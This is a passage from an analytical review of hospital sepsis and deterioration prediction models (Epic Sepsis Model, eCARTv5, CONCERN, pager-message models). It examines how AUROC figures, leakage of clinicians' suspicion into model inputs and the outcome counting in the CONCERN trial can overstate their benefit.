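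The last column matters to any hospital that wants to copy another's settings. A threshold of 14 at Michigan identified the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Epic recommends starting at 25, which would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. Wong and colleagues could choose each threshold after they knew who had developed sepsis, but a hospital switching the model on has to estimate its threshold from past patients.

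The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The revised model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count result, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total. Many of the excluded patients must have been septic when they arrived, and no model could have given much warning.

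### Easy comparisons

The two health systems with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, also had by far the shortest visits, with a median of about five hours, compared with 22 hours at Michigan and 30 in Oregon. Most people who leave after five hours went to the emergency department with something minor, and almost any model can rank a patient with sepsis above a patient with a sprained ankle. A high AUROC can therefore come largely from including patients who didn't need a prediction.

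In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters and 0.75 among patients who were admitted. For admitted patients, the best-balanced threshold caught 69% of sepsis cases but flagged more than a third of them all, and about one flag in five was correct. When the researchers instead tested how well every score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

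The way scores are counted can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. They first took one score per stay, as most studies do. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one.

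This method ignores false alerts that a septic patient set off more than eight hours before developing sepsis. If sepsis developed on day four, alerts on each of the first three days would not count as errors. So Tuttle and colleagues also moved through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest recent score and checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

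Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also tested individual scores over short periods and found much higher AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.86. Local retraining may explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also used a harder test, comparing patients only with others who had been in hospital for the same length of time. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, so when researchers pool all the hours, a model gets a higher AUROC simply by giving new arrivals higher scores. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither way of counting settles the matter. However, the hourly figure is closer to what a nurse responding to alerts as they come would experience.

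Epic now cites the four-system study in the model's defence. After a meta-analysis of its decision-support models found large differences between studies, a spokesperson told TechTarget that most of those studies had tested first-generation models and that the current one had passed an independent validation. That is a fair defence of the model's accuracy. But Wong and colleagues concluded from their results that each hospital should still run its own validation, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

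### eCARTv5

General deterioration scores have a stronger record than sepsis models. Churpek and colleagues trained eCARTv5 at seven hospitals in Illinois and tested it at 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island, first on old records and then live. These are its AUROCs for death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

| Test | Admissions | eCARTv5 | NEWS | MEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
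| Old records, 2009–2023 | 1,769,461 | 0.834 | 0.766 | 0.704 |
| Live, 2023–2024 | 205,946 | 0.828 | 0.767 | 0.709 |

On the old records, an eCARTv5 score of 93 or more had a sensitivity of 52% and about ten false alerts for each true one. A NEWS of 5 or more had a sensitivity of 50% and between 17 and 18 false alerts. In the single hospital group that Edelson and colleagues studied, both scores gave about half as many false alerts per true one. So the number of false alerts depended heavily on the hospital, but eCARTv5 kept its advantage over NEWS. At these thresholds, NEWS gave a median of 17 hours' warning, compared with 16 for eCARTv5.

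The model did well in every patient group tested, from heart failure (0.81) to obstetrics (0.91). It also did well without local retraining. One likely reason is that death and transfer to intensive care have recorded times, so researchers can agree on whether and when they happened. But hospitals differ in how readily they transfer patients, and Churpek and colleagues could not separate expected transfers from unexpected ones.

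The eCARTv5 results have some weaknesses. In the old records, its AUROC ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across the three health systems. In the largest system, the older, simpler eCARTv2 scored slightly higher in the paper's figures, at 0.812, which conflicts with the statement in the text that eCARTv5 did best at every hospital. The people who tested eCARTv5 also developed it, and some have ties to the company that sells it, whereas the Michigan researchers had no stake in Epic's model.

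### Why accuracy falls

A sign is weaker evidence of an illness when patients without that illness also show it. Suppose 70% of patients with sepsis breathe fast. If 5% of the other patients in an emergency department do too, fast breathing has a likelihood ratio of 14. On a lung disease ward where 40% of the other patients breathe fast, the ratio is 1.75. A model that learned the relationship in the emergency department will produce many false alerts on the lung ward.

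Statistical associations with sepsis can differ between departments of a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Some of that difference could reflect how many patients each department had, since smaller groups produce fewer significant results. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

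Studies can also use the same name for different definitions. The Houston and Boston studies all used the name Sepsis-3, but Ostermayer and colleagues dated its onset from the rise in the organ failure score, while Dutta and colleagues dated it from the culture or the antibiotics. Tuttle and colleagues report using a shorter version of the organ failure score. The same alert might count as two hours' warning in one of these studies and four in another.

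Hospitals also record different things. In the eCARTv5 tests, one health system often lacked white blood cell results, another lacked entries for mental state, and a third had fewer breathing rate trends. eCARTv5 had its lowest AUROC at the third system, perhaps because it relies heavily on breathing rate. But NEWS also did worst there, so the patients may have been harder to rank by risk.

Old records are also tidier than live ones, because staff correct errors and backdate some vital signs that they enter late. Churpek and colleagues scored 162,335 admissions using both the finished records and the data available at the time. The AUROC was 0.825 with the finished records and 0.817 with the real-time data, so a test on old records alone would have slightly overstated performance.

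Accuracy can change over time at the same hospital. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news site STAT in which the original Epic model's predictive value dropped significantly over time. Patients changed a great deal during the COVID-19 pandemic. Accuracy can also improve. eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.824 on admissions up to 2019 and 0.849 on later ones. NEWS improved too, so the later patients were probably easier to rank. Dutta and colleagues saw no drift in the revised Epic model over less than six months.

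Retraining a model locally should help with most of these problems, but its value is hard to measure because none of the studies ran both versions on the same patients. The version without retraining had an AUROC of 0.86 at Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals, and the retrained version had 0.89 at Dutta and colleagues' hospitals in the same region and year. Retraining also needs a lot of data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters, which would take a small hospital years to collect.

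### From accuracy to benefit

A test on old records uses patients whose care is already over, so it can show that a monitor would have alerted at 3 am, but not whether a nurse would have opened the alert, whether the doctor would have changed the treatment, or whether the change would have helped. Churpek and colleagues make the same point about eCARTv5, writing that a model improves outcomes only if it prompts a life-saving action and the outcome was preventable.

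A high AUROC also doesn't show that the monitor gives staff any new information. Ostermayer and colleagues argue that researchers should test a model against clinicians working without it. Wong and colleagues came closest, by comparing the revised model with the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. But an order is a late sign of suspicion. If a nurse became worried at 6 pm and phoned a doctor at 7, the record may not show her concern until the doctor orders antibiotics at 9. An alert at 8 would then appear to have come an hour before staff suspected anything.

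Testing an algorithm against Sepsis-3 also makes the results depend on clinicians' judgement, because a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a monitor flags a patient whose sepsis nobody ever suspects, the study counts the alert as false, even if the patient dies of sepsis.

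## Experiments on patient records: when the model reads the clinician

A hospital record contains staff decisions as well as measurements. Suppose a doctor suspects at 7 pm that the bowel surgery patient has an infection and orders a blood culture. The order enters the record immediately, long before the laboratory has a result. A model that recalculates at 7:15 can use the order to raise the patient's sepsis score, and its alert then goes to a doctor who already suspects sepsis. This is leakage of clinical suspicion, in which a model uses data that exist only because clinicians already suspected the problem.

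In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues distinguish data that come from the clinician, such as the decision to order a non-routine test, from data that come from the patient's body, such as the test result. The decision can be the better predictor, because staff rarely draw blood at a time like 3 am unless they are worried about the patient. They cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count had better three-year survival, on average, than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual time.

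### Predicting death from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues wanted to see how accurate a model could be with little except clinicians' actions, so they trained neural networks on billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. A bill lists what staff did on the first calendar day of the stay, such as an electrocardiogram, two blood tests for heart damage and an aspirin tablet, but contains no test results, vital signs or notes. The networks also had basic facts such as age, type of insurance and whether the admission was an emergency. The researchers compared the networks' AUROCs with the best published results of a model that used the full records of 216,221 patients at two hospitals.

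| Outcome | Billing data | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

They conclude that a model with similar accuracy may get it from clinicians' behaviour, and that a model meant to guide individual decisions should have to beat these figures.

For deaths, the billing model ranked 11% of random pairs wrongly, more than twice the full-record model's 5%. Demographic and admission details alone captured most of the signal, so some of the billing model's accuracy doesn't depend on clinicians' suspicions. An 85-year-old who arrives as an emergency is more likely to die than a 30-year-old who comes in for a planned operation, whatever any doctor thinks. The experiment shows that a model can reach a high AUROC without any vital signs. To find out whether a particular monitor depends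 on clinicians' suspicions, researchers have to test it on data from before clinicians acted.

### The Epic model before anyone had acted

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between October 2018 and December 2020. The model had already calculated a score every 20 minutes during these hospitalisations. Sepsis developed in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

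The researchers first looked for signs that staff suspected sepsis, namely an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The first order was most often for lactate (47%), followed by antibiotics (24%) and blood cultures (20%).

They then took the model's highest score for each hospitalisation up to a cut-off time, and moved the cut-off earlier. The alert threshold was a score of 6, as in the 2021 Michigan test.

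| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any treatment sign | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At the earliest cut-off, 5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, the same rate as among all patients, so an alert at that point gave no information about a patient's risk of sepsis.

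Out of every 100 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 20 before staff had ordered anything, 18 after an order but before the patient met the criteria, and 41 only after the patient had met them. It never flagged the other 21. An ordinary validation counts the 18 as early detections, although staff had already begun to test or treat those patients.

The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers used only the blood culture order as the cut-off, and 0.61 when they used only the fluids order. Kamran and colleagues suggest that clinicians order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Fluids are a weaker test of leakage because staff ordered them for fewer than a third of the patients with sepsis, and typically a few minutes after the patient met the criteria.

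The original model's inputs included antibiotics. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that her team suspects some of the model's data encode, perhaps unintentionally, clinicians' suspicion that a patient has sepsis.

### How much of the fall is leakage?

The smaller number of clinical orders in the record doesn't explain all of a sepsis model's loss of accuracy before treatment, because early prediction is harder for any model. The record held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria to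 0.51 for those made before the first sign of treatment.

The model without orders lost 0.09 and the Epic model lost 0.15. This suggests that roughly three fifths of the Epic model's drop comes from having to predict earlier and two fifths from its dependence on what clinicians did. The split is uncertain because the nursing scores in the model without orders may also partly reflect clinicians' suspicion.

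The test also put both models at a disadvantage. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while those who never developed it stayed a median of 86 hours. For each patient with no sepsis and no suspicious orders, the highest score from the whole stay counted, and the maximum of several hundred scores tends to be higher than the maximum of a dozen. This may explain why the Epic model did slightly worse than guessing.

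Even so, a model that was useful before treatment should have done better than 0.47. The original Epic model couldn't tell patients apart during the period when an alert could have changed their treatment.

In a similar test of the revised Epic model, Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the model's AUROC fell only slightly at each of the four health systems.

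| Health system | Before sepsis | Before the first order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The rise at Michigan from 0.47 to 0.80 overstates the improvement. Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients, while Wong and colleagues also included people whom the emergency department sent home, who are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. The revised model was also live, so its alerts could have led doctors to order cultures and start antibiotics, creating the evidence of suspected infection that the Sepsis-3 definition requires. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the effect was probably small because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new model.

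### When clinicians would have started treatment

Clinicians may want to treat well before a patient meets the definition that a model learns to predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8).

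A model could therefore predict Sepsis-3 perfectly three hours ahead and still prompt treatment four hours later than these clinicians wanted. The revised Epic model's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before sepsis at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth, but 7.3 hours at Michigan and 10.3 hours in Oregon. If the survey's seven hours applied to those patients, the typical correct alert would have come too late at Emory and MetroHealth.

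In practice, though, clinicians are slower than the survey suggests. Among the Michigan patients who received antibiotics, the order came a median of 55 minutes before they met the sepsis criteria, which were defined differently from the survey's. All eight patients in the survey had sepsis, so it couldn't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated. The clinicians also had the relevant facts on one page and no other patients waiting. A monitor could still help by bringing actual treatment times closer to those that clinicians recommend when they read a case description.

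### Using nurses' suspicion on purpose

The sepsis researchers treat clinicians' suspicion as contamination. The developers of CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) treat it as the signal they want. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, set out the framework behind the system, which they call HPM-ExpertSignals. It has three steps:

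1. Find patterns in how clinicians use the record system.
2. Interpret those patterns as signs of what the clinicians know and have decided.
3. Use the patterns in a model that predicts patients' outcomes.

CONCERN mostly counts nurses' entries over the past 12 hours and ignores the values. A breathing rate of 14 counts the same as one of 28, though the weight of either depends on whether nurses commonly take that measurement at that hour. The developers reason that a nurse who measures more than policy requires probably saw something worth measuring.

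The model has 15 such features and splits each into common and uncommon times, making 30. They include checks of each vital sign, comments attached to a reading, medicines given as needed, and scheduled medicines that the nurse withheld. The model also scans nursing notes for 21 kinds of content, including pain, an abnormal mental state and general concern. Every hour it rates the patient green, yellow or red.

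Two of the features had a consistently strong signal, and nurses could explain why. Breathing rate is the one vital sign that staff still count by hand for patients who aren't on a ventilator, so an extra count takes deliberate effort. Comments on oxygen saturation often mean the nurse keeps turning up the oxygen to hold the reading normal. The bowel surgery patient's saturation was 95% at both 6 pm and 10 pm, and a comment at 8 pm such as "needed more oxygen" would have recorded the change that those readings didn't show.

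The system uses charting that nurses already do, so it avoids the extra forms that the Worry Factor and the Dutch checklist require, but problems with charting also affect its signal. Clinicians who tried a prototype pointed out that nurses sometimes enter several hours of observations in one batch, so the signal can arrive late. Rossetti and colleagues list other influences on charting, including local policy, a nurse's experience and how many patients she has. If a nurse is too busy to chart her worry, the system may still rate the patient green.

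### What the 42 hours measure

Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN on records from two academic medical centres in the northeastern United States. The outcome was whichever came first of death, cardiac arrest, an unexpected transfer to intensive care, a rapid response call or sepsis. In a statistical model that included CONCERN, MEWS and NEWS together, a red CONCERN score was associated with 6.7 times the hazard (the momentary risk of an event) of a green one. The hazard ratio for a high score compared with a low one was 1.7 for MEWS and 1.6 for NEWS.

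MEWS and NEWS use nearly the same vital signs, so that comparison splits their predictive value between them. A patient with high scores on both would have about 2.8 times the hazard, still well below 6.7. Charting therefore carried information that the two scores lacked, and can't simply have reflected rules that require more frequent checks when a score is high. But two of the five events, rapid response calls and sepsis, depend directly on staff suspecting a problem, so the result is partly circular, as in the ward studies of nurses' worry.

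The best-known claim about CONCERN is that it detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. The researchers calculated each score's likelihood ratio at various times before an event. A red CONCERN score 48 hours beforehand was about as informative as a high MEWS or NEWS six hours beforehand, and the 42 hours is the difference between those times.

The comparison was between the strength of CONCERN's signal and that of two simple vital sign scores. It did not measure how long before a NEWS alert the CONCERN alert came in the same patient. A patient whom nurses had watched closely for a week could be rated red throughout, and the red rating would then be informative at 48 hours without showing when to act.

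Later descriptions leave out this detail. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, says the system predicts deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than typical methods. The project's page, Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, says that nurses' surveillance patterns help to predict and prevent deterioration two days earlier than other scores. Both claims compare the system with other methods, not with the nurses' own awareness. If no nurse had noticed anything, there would have been no unusual charting to count. Rossetti and colleagues give an example in which "the nurse is already aware that the patient is at risk", and the system makes her concern visible to the rest of the team.

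### Adding charting to vital signs

CONCERN was designed to work without vital-sign values, so its developers' tests don't show how much a hospital would gain by using both. Wan and colleagues measured this in records of 63,285 intensive care admissions from 208 American hospitals. Each model used data from 36 to 12 hours before the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or left alive. The main measure was the F-measure, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in the same way as the F1 score in the Toronto study.

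| Inputs | F-measure | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Charting frequency | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Wan and colleagues say the combined model's predictive value was three times that of MEWS, but by their figures it was about 2.2 times. False alerts fell from about seven for each true one with MEWS to about three with the combined model, which also found slightly more of the patients who deteriorated. One passage of the paper's text swaps the first two F-measures, but the abstract agrees with the table.

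Patients who later deteriorated had an average of 35 blood pressure readings, compared with 22 for the others. Both groups averaged 1.3 nursing notes. The researchers also looked for a characteristic shape in the timing of checks, such as a sharp rise followed by a plateau, using a method that groups similar curves. This method performed no better than chance. Either the amount of charting matters more than its timing, or intensive care nurses' roughly hourly checks are too infrequent to show a pattern.

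These patients were in intensive care, not on wards. The data had no clock times, so it was impossible to apply CONCERN's distinction between common and uncommon hours.

The choice of comparison patients probably also made the models look better than they were. The data for patients who left intensive care alive came from their last day and a half there, when staff were preparing to move them and had good reason to check them less. On a working unit, a model has to separate patients at risk from everyone else, including those who are still very ill but will recover.

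### Pager messages

A study of pager messages shows how much this kind of hindsight can help a model. An earlier model that used all the messages sent during a hospital stay predicted deterioration with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* limited the model to messages available at the time of each prediction, and the AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.72. The researchers think messages about discharge arrangements may have helped the earlier model, because patients about to go home are unlikely to deteriorate.

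The study covered 1,519,445 messages about 111,346 stays on ordinary wards at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Software converted the ten latest messages about a patient into numbers that represent their meaning, and a neural network used them to estimate the risk of a rapid response call, an unplanned intensive care transfer or a cardiac arrest. A message such as "ICU bed ready for him" would reveal that a transfer was already planned, so the researchers deleted all messages sent in the three hours before an event. They acknowledge that some messages like this may remain.

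These are the results for events within 12 hours.

| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 0.72 | 14% | 6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.77 | 17% | 4% |
| Both | 0.80 | 25% | 10% |

The message and index scores were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3, which fits the idea that staff write to each other about things the index doesn't capture.

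The combined model was worst at predicting rapid response calls, with an AUROC of 0.73 at 12 hours, and best at predicting cardiac arrests, at 0.95. If it were mainly picking up clinicians' decisions to escalate care, it should have predicted the calls best, since calls are decisions and cardiac arrests are not. This is some of the better evidence that clinicians' messages contain information about patients' physical condition as well as staff's plans, though arrests were rare and the index contributed to the result.

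But the messages leave out any concern that staff didn't write down. In 28% of the deteriorations, staff had sent no message about the patient in the previous 12 hours, and in 54% they had sent none in the previous six. The test included only stays with at least one message in the 12-hour period, so the combined model's sensitivity of 25% would be nearer 18% across all events.

### Who already knows

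The same kind of data makes the sepsis monitor useless and CONCERN apparently valuable because their alerts go to different people. A doctor who has ordered a blood culture learns nothing from a sepsis alert triggered by that order. But if a nurse has checked a patient's breathing three times since 6 pm, the covering doctor and the outreach nurse may not know, so an alert based on those checks could be news to them.

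Kamran and colleagues' cut-off, the first relevant order, is therefore the right one for testing alerts that go to the people who write orders. It wouldn't be fair for testing an alert that tells a doctor about a nurse's concern, because a nurse's extra checks usually come before a doctor's order. To test that kind of alert, researchers would need to know when the doctor first heard about the problem.

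Automatically passing on nurses' concern is more useful when they haven't already voiced it. Nurses at the Mayo Clinic phoned a clinician in at least nine cases out of ten when their worry rose, so an alert built from their charting would mostly have repeated a phone call. On the Dutch surgical wards, nurses called the doctor about only one worry in ten when the vital signs were normal. An automatic alert could have passed on the other nine, including those that a nurse had sensibly decided to handle herself. Such alerts might help most on wards like those in Ontario, where nurses hesitated to call for fear of being wrong. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Sarah Rossetti, who led the CONCERN work, as saying that the aim is to make nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team. Pager messages have already reached one colleague, but the Vanderbilt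 researchers intended their predictions for rapid response teams, who usually wouldn't have seen the messages.

Staff also need to know where a score comes from, or they may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a nurse's worry has a likelihood ratio of 4 on the hypothetical ward, where 1% of patient-shifts include a deterioration. Her worry raises the chance of deterioration to about 4%. If a doctor hears from the nurse and then sees a red score based entirely on her extra checks, the chance is still about 4%, but he may treat the two as independent and multiply the odds by 4 again, which gives about 14%.

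The nurse can make the same mistake. If she takes a red score as confirmation of her worry, she may check the patient more often, and the extra entries will keep the score high. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a similar problem with test orders. A doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal, but the model still rates the patient high risk because of the order. If the doctor responds with further tests, the record shows more signs of suspicion, and the model's inputs become less like the data it was trained on.

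They also see a use for the distinction between data on clinicians' actions and data on patients' bodies. A hospital could run one model on what staff have done and another on raw data such as a scan. If the first rated a patient low risk and the second rated the same patient high risk, either the scan model would be wrong or the staff would have missed something, and someone could review the case.

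Hindsight leakage is a separate problem, in which a model uses data that isn't available at the time of the prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* found models that predicted an outcome of a hospital stay from that stay's diagnostic codes, such as predicting death in hospital from a code for brain death. Staff finalise these codes only after discharge, so such a model wouldn't work for patients still on the ward, whoever received its predictions.

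## Trials and before-and-after studies of deployed systems

An accurate monitor doesn't necessarily help patients, so researchers have to compare patients treated with and without it. The largest such test of nurses' concern is the randomised trial of CONCERN, the system that rates patients by how nurses chart. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in New York and Massachusetts, as reported in the preprint *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. On 37 of the units, nurses, doctors and other prescribers saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name in the list that opens when they log in, and could click it to see the reasons for the rating. On the other 37 units, the software ran without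 showing staff anything, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2019). The icon did not interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept the same rules for escalating care on both sets of units.

The developers limited the number of warnings by setting the software to rate about 2% of patients red and 10% yellow, according to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021). Another passage of the protocol gives 20–25% for yellow. The developers expected yellow ratings to help most, because clinicians usually already know that a red patient is deteriorating.

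The trial lasted a year in each of the two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. The table groups the stays by first event.

| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |
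| None (left hospital alive) | 30,754 (93.1%) | 25,521 (91.6%) | |

The hazard of death was 35.6% lower on the CONCERN units (95% confidence interval, 22% to 47% lower), and the hazard of an unplanned transfer was 24.9% higher. The difference in cardiac arrests could easily be due to chance.

The death rate fell by 0.40 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. NEJM Journal Watch gives the same death rates and one-in-250 figure for the published version. Applying the adjusted hazard ratio to the usual-care death rate gives a slightly smaller difference of 0.34 points, or one fewer death for about every 295 patients.

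Relative figures have misled some readers. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who did not work on the trial, said that a third of the patients would have died without the system. By the trial's figures, about four in every thousand would have. That would still be a very large benefit from an icon in a patient list, so it is worth checking how the researchers arrived at it.

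### Which deaths the trial counted

The five rows of the table add up to exactly 33,024 and 27,869, so each stay appears in only one row. A patient who developed sepsis, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care and then died is not counted as a death. The preprint confirms this, describing the 181 and 265 as patients whose first negative event was death. The registry entry named a simpler primary outcome, the number of patients who died in hospital. The published rates of 0.55% and 0.95% match the first-event counts rather than a count of every death.

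The choice matters because CONCERN increased transfers. Suppose the bowel surgery patient is on a usual-care ward, dies there on her fourth day and is counted as a death. If she is on a CONCERN ward instead, a doctor sees a red icon on the third day and sends her to intensive care, where she dies on the sixth. She is then counted as a transfer, so the CONCERN group has one death fewer even though she still died.

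Based on the hazard ratios, the CONCERN units would have had roughly 281 deaths instead of 181, and 404 transfers instead of 505, at the usual-care hazard. They therefore had about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected. If every extra transfer was a patient who would have died on the ward but died in intensive care instead, the whole benefit would disappear.

That worst case is unlikely. About 16% of the London patients whom Whebell and colleagues followed from a high warning score to critical care died there. At that rate, the reclassified deaths would account for only about 16 of the 100. But patients who would otherwise have died on the ward are sicker than the average transfer, and if half of them died anyway, half of the apparent benefit would disappear.

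Deaths after the other first events could also change the result. Sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer came first for 2,089 patients on CONCERN units and 2,083 on usual-care units, and these patients were probably at much higher risk of dying than the rest. If 15% of them died in each group, total mortality would be 1.5% with CONCERN and 2.1% without it, a reduction of about 28% instead of 36%. The difference would disappear if about 24% of these patients died on CONCERN units and 15% on usual-care units. So CONCERN probably reduced deaths if the two groups were otherwise comparable, but 35.6% is an unreliable estimate of the reduction.

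The trial appears to have counted relatively few of the hospitals' deaths. In the protocol, the researchers expected about 37.5 deaths per 10,000 days in hospital, but they counted only about 13 on the usual-care units. Some of the gap must come from the patients they excluded.

### Patients who moved and patients who dropped out

The researchers assigned each unit to one group. So many patients changed units during their stays that the researchers abandoned their plan to compare whole units, according to the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025). They instead analysed individual patients, whose group could change over time. They counted each death towards the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift when it occurred.

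Under this rule, if a patient is monitored for a week on a CONCERN ward, moves to a usual-care ward and dies the next day, the death counts as a usual-care death. The opposite error can also occur. If patients moved in both directions for reasons unrelated to the icon, mixing the groups would usually make a real effect look smaller. It would exaggerate the effect only if patients close to death tended to move to usual-care units.

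The usual-care group may have had sicker patients, because by chance it had more of the intensive care beds. The preprint's list of units shows 25 wards and 12 intensive care units in that group, and 28 wards and nine intensive care units in the CONCERN group. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care at the time, which deals with most of this problem. The adjustment can't remove differences between individual intensive care units, though. The trial had only 21 of them and took place during a pandemic, so a few units with unusually sick patients could have affected the result.

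The exclusions could also have lowered the count of deaths on units with the warning system. The researchers left out patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only order before any of the trial's events, and a warning can lead staff to write such an order. If a red icon prompted a doctor to talk with a dying patient's family, and the family agreed to comfort care, the patient's death would not have been counted. On a usual-care unit, the same patient might have died without an order and been counted. Nothing in the preprint shows that this happened often, but a count of exclusions by group would help to rule it out.

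### The missing comparison

The preprint's abstract and Liu's *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, a summary of the published version, both report that CONCERN shortened hospital stays by 11.2%. But both also give an adjusted ratio of about 0.914, which means a reduction of 8.6%. The average stays, 157.9 and 172.7 hours, also differ by 8.6%, or nearly 15 hours. The smaller figure fits Columbia University's description of a saving of more than half a day.

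Liu also advises hospitals to add intensive care beds before they adopt the system. By the estimate above, the extra transfers came to about 25 per hospital over a year, or one every two weeks, so most large hospitals could probably absorb them.

The comparison group is the most important limitation for judging what concern adds, because usual-care units had no new display. A green, yellow or red icon based only on vital signs and blood tests might have reduced deaths just as much. Some of the effect could also have come from how the system was introduced. The research team held engagement sessions, trained staff and gave out posters and pocket cards about deterioration scores, which may have made people on the units using the system more watchful.

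Nurses may also have changed how they charted. A nurse who knows that extra entries can turn an icon yellow can use them to signal her worry to a doctor she doesn't want to phone. Gleason thought the system might encourage this. She also pointed out that a worried relative or care assistant can prompt extra entries, so the signal may not reflect only the nurse's worry. The developers had planned to update the model every three months in case charting habits shifted, but after an interim check at the first health system they decided this was unnecessary and used one version throughout.

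### Randomised trials of alerts from physiological data

Most deployed monitors rely on vital signs and blood tests, and the randomised evidence for them is weaker than for CONCERN. Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis ran two trials of the same type of alert. In the first, *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), the software notified a ward nurse. Of the patients with an alert, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of those without, so the alerts did identify very sick patients. But patients with alerts went to intensive care and died as often whether or not their nurse received the notification.

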